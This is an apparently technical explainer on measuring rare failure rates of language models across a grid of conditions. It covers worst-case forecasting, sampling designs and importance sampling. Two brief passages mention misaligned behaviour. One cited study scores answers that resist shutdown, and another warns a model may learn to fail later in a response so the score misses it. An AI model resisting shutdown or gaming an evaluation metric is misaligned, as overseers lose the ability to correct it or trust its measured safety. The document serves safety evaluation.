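A run in a bad cell of the running grid fails only one time in ten, so the evaluator needs about 29 runs in that cell for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Doing 29 runs in each of 3,000 cells takes 87,000 runs. Single runs in fresh cells require fewer runs in total, since 30,000 of them have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure from a bad cell. A single failure doesn't prove that its cell is bad, but another 50 runs there would usually show whether it is.

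An evaluator has to test more cells to find a bad one as bad cells become rarer. If only one of the 10,000 cells were bad, an evaluator who never repeated a cell would have to test 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of including it. The evaluator can't tell from the grid rate how rare the bad cells are, because the rate might be almost the same with one bad cell as with ten if that one were bad enough.

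Testing 3,000 random cells also doesn't give a useful upper limit on the worst cell's failure rate. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the sample includes at least one cell from the worst 0.1% of the grid, but the worst cell may have a far higher failure rate than any cell in the sample.

### Forecasting the worst cell

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations, offers a way to estimate what lies beyond the sample. Let F(t) be the share of cells with a rate of at most t. If an evaluator draws n cells independently, the chance that none of their rates exceeds t is F(t)^n. The chance that the worst one does is therefore

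1 − F(t)^n.

For the grid in the running example, F(0.05) is 0.999, so a random sample of 1,000 cells has a 63% chance of including at least one with a failure rate above 5%. The formula also applies to prompts if F describes the failure probabilities of individual prompts.

The evaluator doesn't know F, so Angell and colleagues tried using the observed distribution in its place. They split their 7,725 rewordings at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and predicted the chance of exceeding various thresholds in the other 70%. The predictions were close to the results.

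This was a fairly easy test, though. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the first, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request had none in the first set was about 1 in 7,000. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

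The observed distribution also assigns zero probability to any rate above the highest one sampled. If no sampled cell has a rate above 5%, the estimate of F(0.05) is 1, and the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding 5% for any n. Estimating the chance of higher rates requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory suggests possible shapes, because under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws approximately follows a distribution from one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull.

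Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family for their forecasts of worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among n prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the failure probability p of each prompt in an evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
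4. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that −log p falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds. It then falls to 1.33 at 10,000 prompts and 0.89 at 100,000. The forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 13%, even if no prompt in the evaluation failed that often.

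#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models from 2024 for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the simpler ones 72% of the time, which would make the models look safer than they were.

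Forecasts from larger evaluation sets were more accurate. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts were probably off by a factor of thousands.

The same method can forecast the share of prompts above a threshold. Its average error on this task was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. The simpler method did so much worse because a moderate error in the height of the tail can become a huge error in the share of prompts above the threshold.

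A second test was closer to a condition grid. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts from combinations of 21 subject areas, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three ways of using examples. For each multiple-choice question, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, under any of these prompts. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%. It rose to about 55% on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above one half. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, and the method still did well on them.

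Most of the misuse tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, as a proxy for the failure probability. The researchers could calculate this in a single pass through the model, without grading whole responses. A smaller test sampled responses to 10,000 prompts per substance, usually 100 per prompt, and checked them for the keyword. Its forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but the test excluded substances on which the model already failed often and extended the forecasts to at most 10,000 prompts.

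These forecasts have no intervals, so their coverage can't be checked. The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The largest extrapolation was just under three orders of magnitude, but a developer who tests a thousand prompts and serves a billion would need to extrapolate by six.

#### What a hidden cluster does to a forecast

A group of bad cells that the sample misses can make such a forecast badly wrong even when the assumption of a shared distribution holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the forecast's error into parts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high when the line is fitted to ten points. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. Another part, which they call the occupancy term, makes the forecast too low if deployment includes a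 rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation lacks.

The running grid is an extreme example. Suppose the evaluator could perfectly measure the rates of 1,000 distinct random cells. There would be a 35% chance that the sample included none of the ten bad cells. In that case, every measured rate would be 1 in 100,000, and any sensible extrapolation would give the worst cell the same rate. Its true rate is 10,000 times higher. Better curve-fitting would not help, because the ordinary cells carry no information about the bad ones.

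Real prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic user prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst case among another 2,050. Jones and colleagues instead found mostly high forecasts, probably because their prompts all came from a few fixed templates, whereas WildChat's come from many users with different purposes. The WildChat result is the better guide for an evaluator with a varied grid.

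Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets. They warn that a model may learn to score better without becoming safer, for instance by failing later in its response, in a part the score doesn't cover.

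Checking the shape of the tail before trusting a forecast takes a lot of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used toxicity scores to estimate the tail index, which is above zero when a tail is heavy in the statisticians' sense. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller samples had all passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

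Zhou also found that even the larger samples gave misleading index values of about 0.9 to 1.2, because toxicity scores cluster near their maximum of 1. After a transformation that removed this limit, the index was close to zero and the heavy tail disappeared. The scores measured how toxic a response was, not how often the model failed, but failure probabilities also have a maximum of 1. The double logarithm in the Gumbel method removes that limit too, but ten points are still too few to establish that the tail is straight.

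### When the size of the harm has no limit

So far every run has counted as 0 or 1. An evaluator may instead want to estimate the average harm per run, in money or injuries, where one event can do more harm than millions of others combined. This is much harder, and fresh random sampling does not solve the problem.

Suppose that 20,000 runs cause no harm. The model may be harmless, or one run in 10 million may cause a loss of $10 billion, which makes the average harm $1,000 per run. The dangerous model would still show no harm in 20,000 runs 99.8% of the time. An interval for the average harm with 95% coverage must contain $1,000 at least 95% of the time on the dangerous model. Because the two models almost always produce identical data, the interval must also contain $1,000 at least 94.8% of the time on the harmless one. If the disaster is ten times rarer and a thousand times larger, the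 average harm rises a hundredfold and the disaster is even harder to detect. Repeating the argument rules out every finite upper limit on the average harm.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) established the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove a modern version for data that can be arbitrarily large in both directions. Any rule with 95% coverage for every distribution with a finite mean must then include each possible value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true distribution is, so its expected width is infinite.

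Because harm can't be negative, observing large harms is evidence that the average harm is large, so we can set a lower limit on the average. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* why there is no useful upper limit without further restrictions.

A larger sample does not remove the problem, because no fixed size is enough for every distribution. The central limit theorem applies to any distribution with a finite variance, but the sample size needed for a good normal approximation depends on the distribution. The evaluator therefore needs a limit on the distribution that comes from outside the data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual choices as a known maximum, a known variance or a condition on the tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows that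 a known upper bound on a moment, such as the variance, can replace the maximum, but that some such bound is necessary.

The upper limit on average harm then depends heavily on the assumed largest possible loss, B. After n harmless runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3B/n. With 20,000 runs, that is $1.5 million per run if B is $10 billion, but $1.50 if B is $10,000. The runs can't show which value of B is right, because they contain no losses.

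Evaluators can avoid this choice by estimating how often harm exceeds a threshold, which is again a rate. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of error severity in open models, reports expected errors per million queries above six severity levels, with Wilson intervals. For one Mistral model, the count falls from 154,693 above level 1.5 to 250 above level 4.0. The second figure is based on a single error in about 4,000 queries, and its 95% interval runs from about 44 to 1,400 per million. Unlike an average, this count does not depend on how much harm each error above level 4.0 causes.

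## How should a fixed number of runs be spread over the grid?

The evaluator has to decide which cells get the 20,000 runs. Drawing a fresh random cell for every run gives a valid interval, but a planned design might give a narrower one with the same number of runs. The evaluator can specify each of the designs below before seeing any results.

### Many cells once, or a few cells often

With m runs in each random cell and n runs in total, the variance formula for reused cells becomes

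(m · Var(c) + E[c(1 − c)])/n.

If the number of runs is the only constraint, one run per cell is best. On the running grid, the numerator is 11 per 100,000 with one run per cell, 20 with ten and 110 with a hundred.

New cells usually cost something too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats when they do:

m* = √( E[c(1 − c)]/Var(c) × cost of a new cell/cost of a run ).

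They applied it to coding problems, giving 16 models five runs on each of 99 problems under two prompts. Repeats added little information, because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. If a new problem costs as much as ten runs, the formula gives about two runs per problem. For the grid in the running example it gives ten runs per cell, because a bad cell fails on only one run in ten, so a second run there still adds information.

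The formula minimises variance, but the resulting design does not necessarily give the narrowest honest interval. Suppose adding a cell uses as much of the budget as ten runs. A budget equivalent to 20,000 runs then covers either 1,818 cells with one run each or 1,000 cells with ten. The second design has a third of the variance. But if no failures occur, the honest upper limit is 0.20% for the first design and 0.37% for the second, because the limit depends on the number of cells.

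Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing several problems from the same template affects a test's precision. The score on a test of 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. In the second case, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%. Qiu also estimated the correlation within templates from 15 other questions and widened the interval to match, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for tests that drew many problems from few templates.

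This correction works when the pilot questions resemble the rest. If the pilot missed the ten bad cells in the example grid, the interval would stay almost as narrow as before.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the grid into groups called strata, fixes the number of runs in each, and averages the strata's failure rates using their weights. Under proportional allocation, a stratum with weight W gets a share W of the runs. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of their 1979 paper, give the variance as

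variance under random sampling − (1/n) · Σ W_h (p_h − p)²,

where p_h is the rate in stratum h. The subtracted term can't be negative, so proportional allocation never does worse than random sampling.

If every cell is a stratum, each gets two runs, and removing the variance between cells cuts the total variance by about 9%. The standard error falls from 7.4 to 7.1 per 100,000. The gain must be small when failures are rare. No cell rate exceeds the worst-cell rate, so the average of c² is at most p times the worst-cell rate. The share of the variance that lies between cells therefore can't exceed the worst-cell rate, which is 10% here.

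The Clopper–Pearson interval for the total number of failures keeps its 95% coverage, even when all the bad cells share one interaction. The total is now a sum of independent results with unequal probabilities, and Hoeffding proved in 1956 that such a count is, in the relevant sense, no more spread out than a binomial count with the same mean. The interval is no narrower than before, though, because it does not account for the 9%.

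#### Neyman allocation

Equal treatment of the cells wastes runs if some vary more than others. The variance of a stratified estimate is Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h, where S_h is the standard deviation of one run in stratum h and n_h is its number of runs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves the general problem of minimising Σ a_h/n_h for a fixed total, and the answer is to make n_h proportional to √a_h. With a_h = W_h²S_h², this gives Neyman allocation:

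n_h ∝ W_h S_h.

A cell with failure rate c has S = √(c(1 − c)), which is 0.3 in a bad cell of the running grid and 0.0032 in an ordinary one. Neyman allocation therefore gives each bad cell about 173 runs and ordinary cells an average of 1.8 each. The variance falls by a further factor of about eight, and the standard error drops to 2.4 per 100,000.

The same paper shows that proportional allocation does minimise the width of an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that every result lies between 0 and 1. With 20,000 runs, that interval extends almost one percentage point either side of the estimate, nearly 90 times the grid rate, so it is too wide to be useful for rare failures.

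A confidence interval with guaranteed coverage also improves less under Neyman allocation than the variance suggests. Suppose the evaluator knows which cells are bad, treats them as one stratum and the rest as another, and splits the permitted 5% error equally between two exact intervals. In a typical study, there are 173 failures in the bad cells and none in the ordinary ones. The combined interval is then about 8 to 36 per 100,000, compared with 1.2 to 36 for random sampling with two failures. The lower end is much better, but the upper end is unchanged because 18,265 clean runs in the ordinary cells can't rule out a failure rate of 24 per 100,000 there.

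In practice the evaluator doesn't know which cells are bad, and S_h depends on the rate the study is meant to estimate. Guessing S_h is risky. An evaluator who has seen GPT-4o refuse in Swahili and Zulu might put half the runs into those two languages, which make up a fifth of the grid. Compared with random sampling, the variance is then about half as large if the bad cells are in those languages, but 58% higher if they are in another language.

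Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, take the guess from a smaller model that answers every question ten times. They group the questions by how much its answers disagree. On a general-knowledge benchmark, proportional allocation over these groups had 91.4% of the squared error of random sampling. Their approximate Neyman allocation had 83.7%, and the ideal Neyman allocation, calculated from the full results, had 82.8%.

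The ideal was only slightly better than random sampling, so coming that close to it, though impressive, gained little. To guard against bad guesses, Liu and colleagues also add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, though the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result can't exceed 0.5. On the running grid, allocating runs by perfect guesses plus 0.75 would give a bad cell only 1.4 times as many runs as an ordinary one, instead of 95 times as many, and would cut the variance by a quarter. Liu and colleagues measured squared error and did not test the coverage of any interval. An algorithm such as *TS-Neyman* (2026) learns the standard deviations as results arrive, but then the design is no longer fixed in advance.

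### Latin hypercubes and orthogonal arrays

With five or six factors, a grid soon has more cells than the evaluator has runs. Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay and colleagues introduced in the same paper, balances each factor separately instead of covering every cell. For the running grid, the evaluator makes a list with each language repeated 2,000 times, shuffles it, and does the same for the system prompts, topics and formats. The first entries in the four lists define the first run, the second entries define the second, and so on up to 20,000 runs. Every level of every factor then gets exactly 2,000 runs.

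Statisticians explain the benefit by splitting the variation between cells into main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. A two-way interaction is whatever a pair of factors adds beyond their main effects, and higher-order interactions are defined in the same way. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) recounts Stein's 1987 proof that a large Latin hypercube sample removes the variance due to main effects and leaves the rest.

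In an orthogonal array of strength t, every combination of levels of any t factors occurs equally often. Owen (1992), in *Orthogonal Arrays for Computer Experiments, Integration and Visualization*, used such arrays to extend the balance from single factors to groups of t. Tang proved in 1993 that an array of strength 2 also removes the variance due to two-way interactions.

Strength 3 is easy to achieve on the running grid. The evaluator numbers the levels of each factor from 0 to 9, takes all 1,000 combinations of language, system prompt and topic, and sets the format to the last digit of the sum of the other three numbers. Any three of the numbers determine the fourth, so every combination of levels from any three factors occurs exactly once. The evaluator can repeat this with new random numberings, for 20 sets in total.

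| Source of variance on the running grid | Share | Weakest design that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 0.2% | Latin hypercube |
| Two-way interactions | 2.2% | Orthogonal array of strength 2 |
| Three-way interaction | 6.6% | Orthogonal array of strength 3 |
| Chance within cells | 90.9% | None |

These designs do much better on some other problems. McKay and colleagues tested theirs on a four-input simulation of a burst water pipe, where the standard deviation of its estimates was about a quarter of that from random sampling. The output was a pressure that changed with the inputs, not a rare yes-or-no event. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, found gains of several orders of magnitude on suitable test functions. But the gain was marginal when they used about a million simulated signals to estimate what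 fraction of black-hole mergers gravitational-wave detectors would pick up.

Failures in language models may depend on one factor more often than the example grid suggests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested models on maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In three cases, a single value of one parameter accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. A Latin hypercube guarantees that such a value gets its full share of runs, which helps find it, but reduces the variance very little. If one language caused nearly all the failures on a grid with the same overall failure rate as the example, about one in 1,000 runs in that language would fail, and balancing the languages would remove less than 0.1% of the variance.

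Confidence intervals for these designs are usually based on a normal approximation. *Robust estimation with latin hypercube sampling* (2025) cites Owen's central limit theorem for Latin hypercubes, and *A central limit theorem for general orthogonal array based space-filling designs* (2014) extends the theory to arrays of any strength. The standard error is harder to estimate because the runs are not independent. McKay and colleagues did not know the bias of their variance estimate, and *Lattice Sampling Revisited* (Owen, 1994) corrected a 1954 formula that was wrong for most practical arrays. Even with the correct standard error, a normal approximation would be poor with two failures in 20,000 runs.

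The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer. It keeps its coverage on an orthogonal array if no failure depends on more factors than the array's strength, because the average failure rate over the array's cells then equals the average over the whole grid. The strength-3 design meets this condition on the running grid.

This guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator reuses one small array. An array of strength 2 needs only 100 cells, so the evaluator could run each of them 200 times. There is a 90% chance that the array omits the bad combination. In that case the evaluator usually observes no failures, and the interval of 0 to 18 per 100,000 contains the true rate of 11. If the array includes the bad combination, the evaluator observes about 20 failures, and the interval starts at about 60 per 100,000, above the true rate. Coverage is therefore about 90%. With ten times as many runs per cell it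 would be close to zero, because the interval for no failures would then end below the true rate.

### Fractional factorial designs and aliasing

Experimenters who want to know which factors matter often run a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen part of the full grid. The drawback is aliasing, where two different effects produce the same pattern in the data. The table below shows half of a small grid with two languages, two system prompts and two topics. The model fails one time in ten when Zulu, the customer-service prompt and a question about medicines occur together, and never otherwise.

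| Language | System prompt | Topic | Prompt × topic | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu (+1) | Customer service (+1) | Medicines (+1) | +1 | 0.1 |
| Zulu (+1) | None (−1) | Weather (−1) | +1 | 0 |
| English (−1) | Customer service (+1) | Weather (−1) | −1 | 0 |
| English (−1) | None (−1) | Medicines (+1) | −1 | 0 |

The language column and the prompt × topic column are identical, so no analysis of these four cells can separate the effect of language from the interaction between prompt and topic. The Zulu rows fail five percentage points more often than the English ones on average, twice the difference in the full grid of eight cells. The average failure rate in these four cells is also twice the average for the full grid. The failure rate in the other four cells is zero, so an evaluator who had chosen that half would have seen no failures.

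Testing a larger fraction of the grid can leave main effects and two-way interactions aliased with higher-order interactions instead of with each other. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of training choices in small language models, tested 16 of the 32 combinations of five on-off choices. Its design separates all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another, but each two-way interaction is aliased with the three-way interaction of the other three choices. This is acceptable if three-way interactions are negligible.

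Other recent studies select even smaller fractions. *TCARD* (2026) tests 21 prompts out of 455 possible combinations of three components. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) selects 242 of the 30,720 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, to estimate 232 parameters of a regression model. Both designs are sensible for finding out what changes an average score. But their intervals are calculated as if any interaction left out of the fitted model were zero. If all the failures are in such an interaction, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

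The safest way to look for a three-way interaction is to test every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. It calculated the interaction by subtracting the baseline and the three separate effects from the actual result. The remainder also includes any two-way interactions, so a large value shows that the constraints combine badly, but not whether all three are needed to cause the problem.

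### Covering arrays

Software testers aim instead to trigger every fault at least once. A covering array of strength t includes every combination of levels of any t factors at least once, though not necessarily equally often. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of ten on-off settings. Testing all combinations takes 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to cover every combination of values for any three settings.

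On the running grid, the orthogonal arrays described above cover all 600 pairs of levels in 100 runs and all 4,000 triples in 1,000 runs, the fewest possible in each case.

The case for covering arrays rests on counts of how many parameters it takes to trigger a software failure. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single parameter value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. NIST (2016) reported that no known failure had involved more than six parameters. These failures were all in conventional software, and there is no comparable count for language models.

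The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out in a study of models that answer questions about images. If the ten system prompts on the running grid differ in both tone and length, the evaluator can treat them as one factor or two. A failure that needs a particular tone, length, language and topic involves three factors if the prompts count as one factor and four if they count as two, so an array of strength 3 is certain to include it only in the first case.

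A bigger difficulty is that a language model may fail only some of the times it meets a bad combination of conditions, whereas a conventional fault appears every time. If the bad combination in the example grid always caused a failure, a covering array of 1,000 runs would certainly find it, compared with a 63% chance for 1,000 random runs. But the combination's actual failure rate is 0.1, so an array that tests it once has a 90% chance of missing the failure. Repeating the array twenty times uses the whole budget of 20,000 runs and still leaves a 12% chance of missing it, hardly better than the 13.5% for the same number of random runs.

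A covering array that tests some combinations more often than others gives a biased estimate of the grid rate unless the evaluator reweights the results. Repeating a balanced array, however, gives a useful limit on the worst case. If the evaluator renumbers the levels at random each time, every triple gets 20 independent runs. If none of the 20,000 runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the worst triple's failure rate, averaged over the remaining factor, is 14%. Under random sampling, the least-tested triple would typically get about six runs, which would raise the limit to about 39%. If every cell instead got two runs and none failed, the limit for the worst cell would be 78%. The array's 14% limit also applies to the worst cell if no failure depends on all four factors.

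## How does importance sampling concentrate runs on conditions that fail?

The fixed designs above gain little on the running example's grid unless the evaluator knows which cells are bad, but importance sampling can start from a rough guess. The evaluator does more runs in cells that seem likely to fail and gives each failure there a smaller weight, so that the estimate still describes the whole grid. A good guess can save many runs, but if it misses some of the bad cells, the evaluator can get a narrow interval around the wrong failure rate.

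### The estimator and its variance

Let π_j be the weight of cell j in the grid, which is 1/10,000 for every cell here, and let c_j be its failure rate. The grid rate is p = Σ π_j c_j. The evaluator draws each run's cell from a proposal, which picks cell j with probability q_j. The importance weight of that cell is w_j = π_j/q_j, and the estimator is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w_i x_i,

where x_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of the cell that run i came from.

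The average contribution of one run is Σ q_j w_j c_j. Since q_j w_j = π_j, this equals Σ π_j c_j = p, so the estimator is unbiased whatever the proposal. The one condition, as Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, points out, is that the proposal must give some probability to every cell that can fail. The variance is

(1/n) · (Σ π_j² c_j/q_j − p²).

A cell adds a lot to this sum if it can fail but has low probability under the proposal. The same algebra works when the evaluator changes the distribution of the model's responses instead of the distribution of cells.

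Suppose the evaluator knows the ten bad cells and draws half the runs from them and half from the whole grid. Each bad cell then has a probability of about 0.05 and a weight of 0.002, and every other cell has a weight of 2. The variance is about 5.5 times lower than with random sampling. For 20,000 runs, the standard error falls from 7.4 to 3.2 per 100,000.

### Why the ideal proposal needs the answer

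If every cell either always failed or never did, the best proposal would be q_j = π_j c_j/p. Every run would then fail and have weight p, so the estimate would have zero variance and a single run would be enough. However, the evaluator would need to know p and all the failing cells beforehand.

When cells fail only some of the time, the best proposal is instead proportional to π_j√c_j. On the running grid, it puts 9% of the runs in the bad cells and cuts the variance about ninefold, much like the Neyman allocation. Drawing cells in proportion to π_j c_j, the share of failures they cause, would put 91% of the runs in the bad cells but give exactly the same variance as random sampling, because the few failures in ordinary cells would get weights of 11.

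A proposal that works well for estimating one quantity can work very poorly for another. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives an example with a bell-shaped distribution. Moving the draws towards the upper tail made the variance of the estimated 1% tail probability 37 times lower, but made the variance of the estimated overall mean 1,433 times higher. Similarly, a proposal designed to find refusals in Zulu may measure harmful compliance poorly.

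### Proposals that miss some bad cells

Now suppose the evaluator has found only five of the ten bad cells and puts all 20,000 runs there. Each run has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and about 2,000 runs fail. The estimate is 5 per 100,000 and the usual 95% interval is 4.8 to 5.2, but the true rate is 11 per 100,000.

Hesterberg's remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a share λ of the runs from the target distribution and the rest from the evaluator's preferred proposal. Every q_j is then at least λπ_j, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Owen shows that when failures are rare, the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random sampling, however bad the preferred proposal is.

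With λ = 0.5, a proposal aimed at the five known bad cells has 9% more variance than random sampling, but it is unbiased. When all ten bad cells are known, λ = 0.5 reduces the variance by 82%, while λ = 0.1 reduces it by only 9%.

Missing some failures may often be harmless. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, point out that judging a proposal by its variance penalises it for missing failures so unlikely that no study of realistic size would include them. They prove that sampling only the most important failure region can be enough if it becomes exponentially more probable than the others as failures get rarer. In the running grid, leaving out the ordinary cells would bias the estimate by only 9%, but leaving out five bad cells that matter as much as the other five would halve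 it. An evaluator who has found some failures usually can't tell how much the missed ones matter, and Bai and colleagues warn of underestimation.

### Why the usual interval can be too narrow

A defensive mixture removes the bias but does not make the usual confidence interval reliable, which is computed from the variance of the observed contributions w_i x_i. If most of the true variance comes from rare failures with large weights, a typical study contains none of them, and its estimated standard error is far too small.

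This happens even with the good proposal, which assigns half the runs to the ten bad cells. About 1,000 runs fail in those cells, each with a weight of 0.002. Failures elsewhere have a weight of 2, but the expected number is only 0.1, so 90% of studies have none. A typical estimate is 10.0 per 100,000, with an estimated standard error of 0.3, a tenth of the true one. The estimate is close to the true rate of 11.0, but its interval of 9.4 to 10.6 misses it. Across studies, the interval contains the true rate only about 19% of the time.

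Smaller values of λ make the problem worse. If only 0.1% of the runs came from the whole grid and the rest from five known bad cells, the largest weights would be about 1,000. More than 99.8% of studies would give an estimate of about 5 per 100,000, but roughly one in 830 would contain a failure with a large weight and give about 5,000 per 100,000.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a general version of this warning. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, whatever the target and the proposal. A low estimated variance therefore can't show that the estimate has converged. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but they also give a practical example. They repeatedly simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted the head counts to represent a coin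 that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million simulations, while the actual error was much larger.

### Honest intervals from bounded weights

If no weight exceeds B = 1/λ, every contribution lies between 0 and B. Methods for the mean of bounded data then give intervals with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. One is the empirical Bernstein interval, whose standard version extends

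σ̂ · √(2 ln(4/α)/n) + 7B · ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1))

on either side of the estimate, where σ̂ is the observed standard deviation of the contributions and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The second term allows for large-weight failures that the study may have missed. With 20,000 runs and B = 2, that term alone is about 100 per 100,000, so the interval is too wide to be useful. Even with unlimited runs, the half-width is 2.96 standard errors instead of 1.96, according to a formula in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025).

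Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a sharper method. For each candidate mean m, an imaginary bettor starts with one unit and bets on the observations at odds that would be fair if m were the true mean. If it is, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The 95% confidence set contains every m against which the bettor has not reached 20 units.

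The case with no failures shows what the weights cost. To argue that the mean is below m, the bettor can stake at most enough to go broke on a contribution of B. Each run without a failure then multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m/B), so the bettor reaches 20 when

(1 − m/B)^n = 0.05, or m ≈ 3B/n.

If none of the n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rule of three's 3/n multiplied by the largest possible weight. With λ = 0.5, that limit is 6/n.

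The table compares four proposal distributions for 20,000 runs, with results in failures per 100,000. The guaranteed interval is a Clopper–Pearson interval for random sampling and a betting interval for the two mixtures, with a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

| Proposal | Typical estimate | Usual 95% interval | Studies in which the usual interval contains the true rate | Guaranteed 95% interval |
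|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 10 | −3.9 to 23.9 | 89% | 1.2 to 36 |
| Half whole grid, half ten bad cells | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.6 | 19% | 9.2 to 47 |
| Half whole grid, half five bad cells | 5.0 | 4.7 to 5.3 | 45% | 4.6 to 42 |
| Five bad cells only | 5.0 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 0% | No useful upper limit |

The betting intervals assume well-chosen stakes and no failure with a weight of 2. Their upper limit is calculated using the largest stake allowed, so one failure with that weight would bankrupt the bettor and leave no useful upper limit. Splitting the money between large and small stakes avoids this and raises 47 to about 54.

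Importance sampling greatly improves the lower end of the guaranteed interval here but makes the upper end slightly worse. Lowering the upper end requires evidence that the other 9,990 cells rarely fail, but the mixture draws only half its runs from the whole grid. Concentrating the runs is therefore worthwhile for showing that failures are common but helps little in showing that they are rare.

### Checking the weights, and how many runs are enough

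The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

which falls well below n when a few weights dominate. It is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the target. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the same quantity to the required sample size. Owen describes estimating the chance that a software project would take more than 70 days. A first proposal gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, because one draw had 43% of the total weight. A better one, with 200,000 draws, gave only 7,470 but cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

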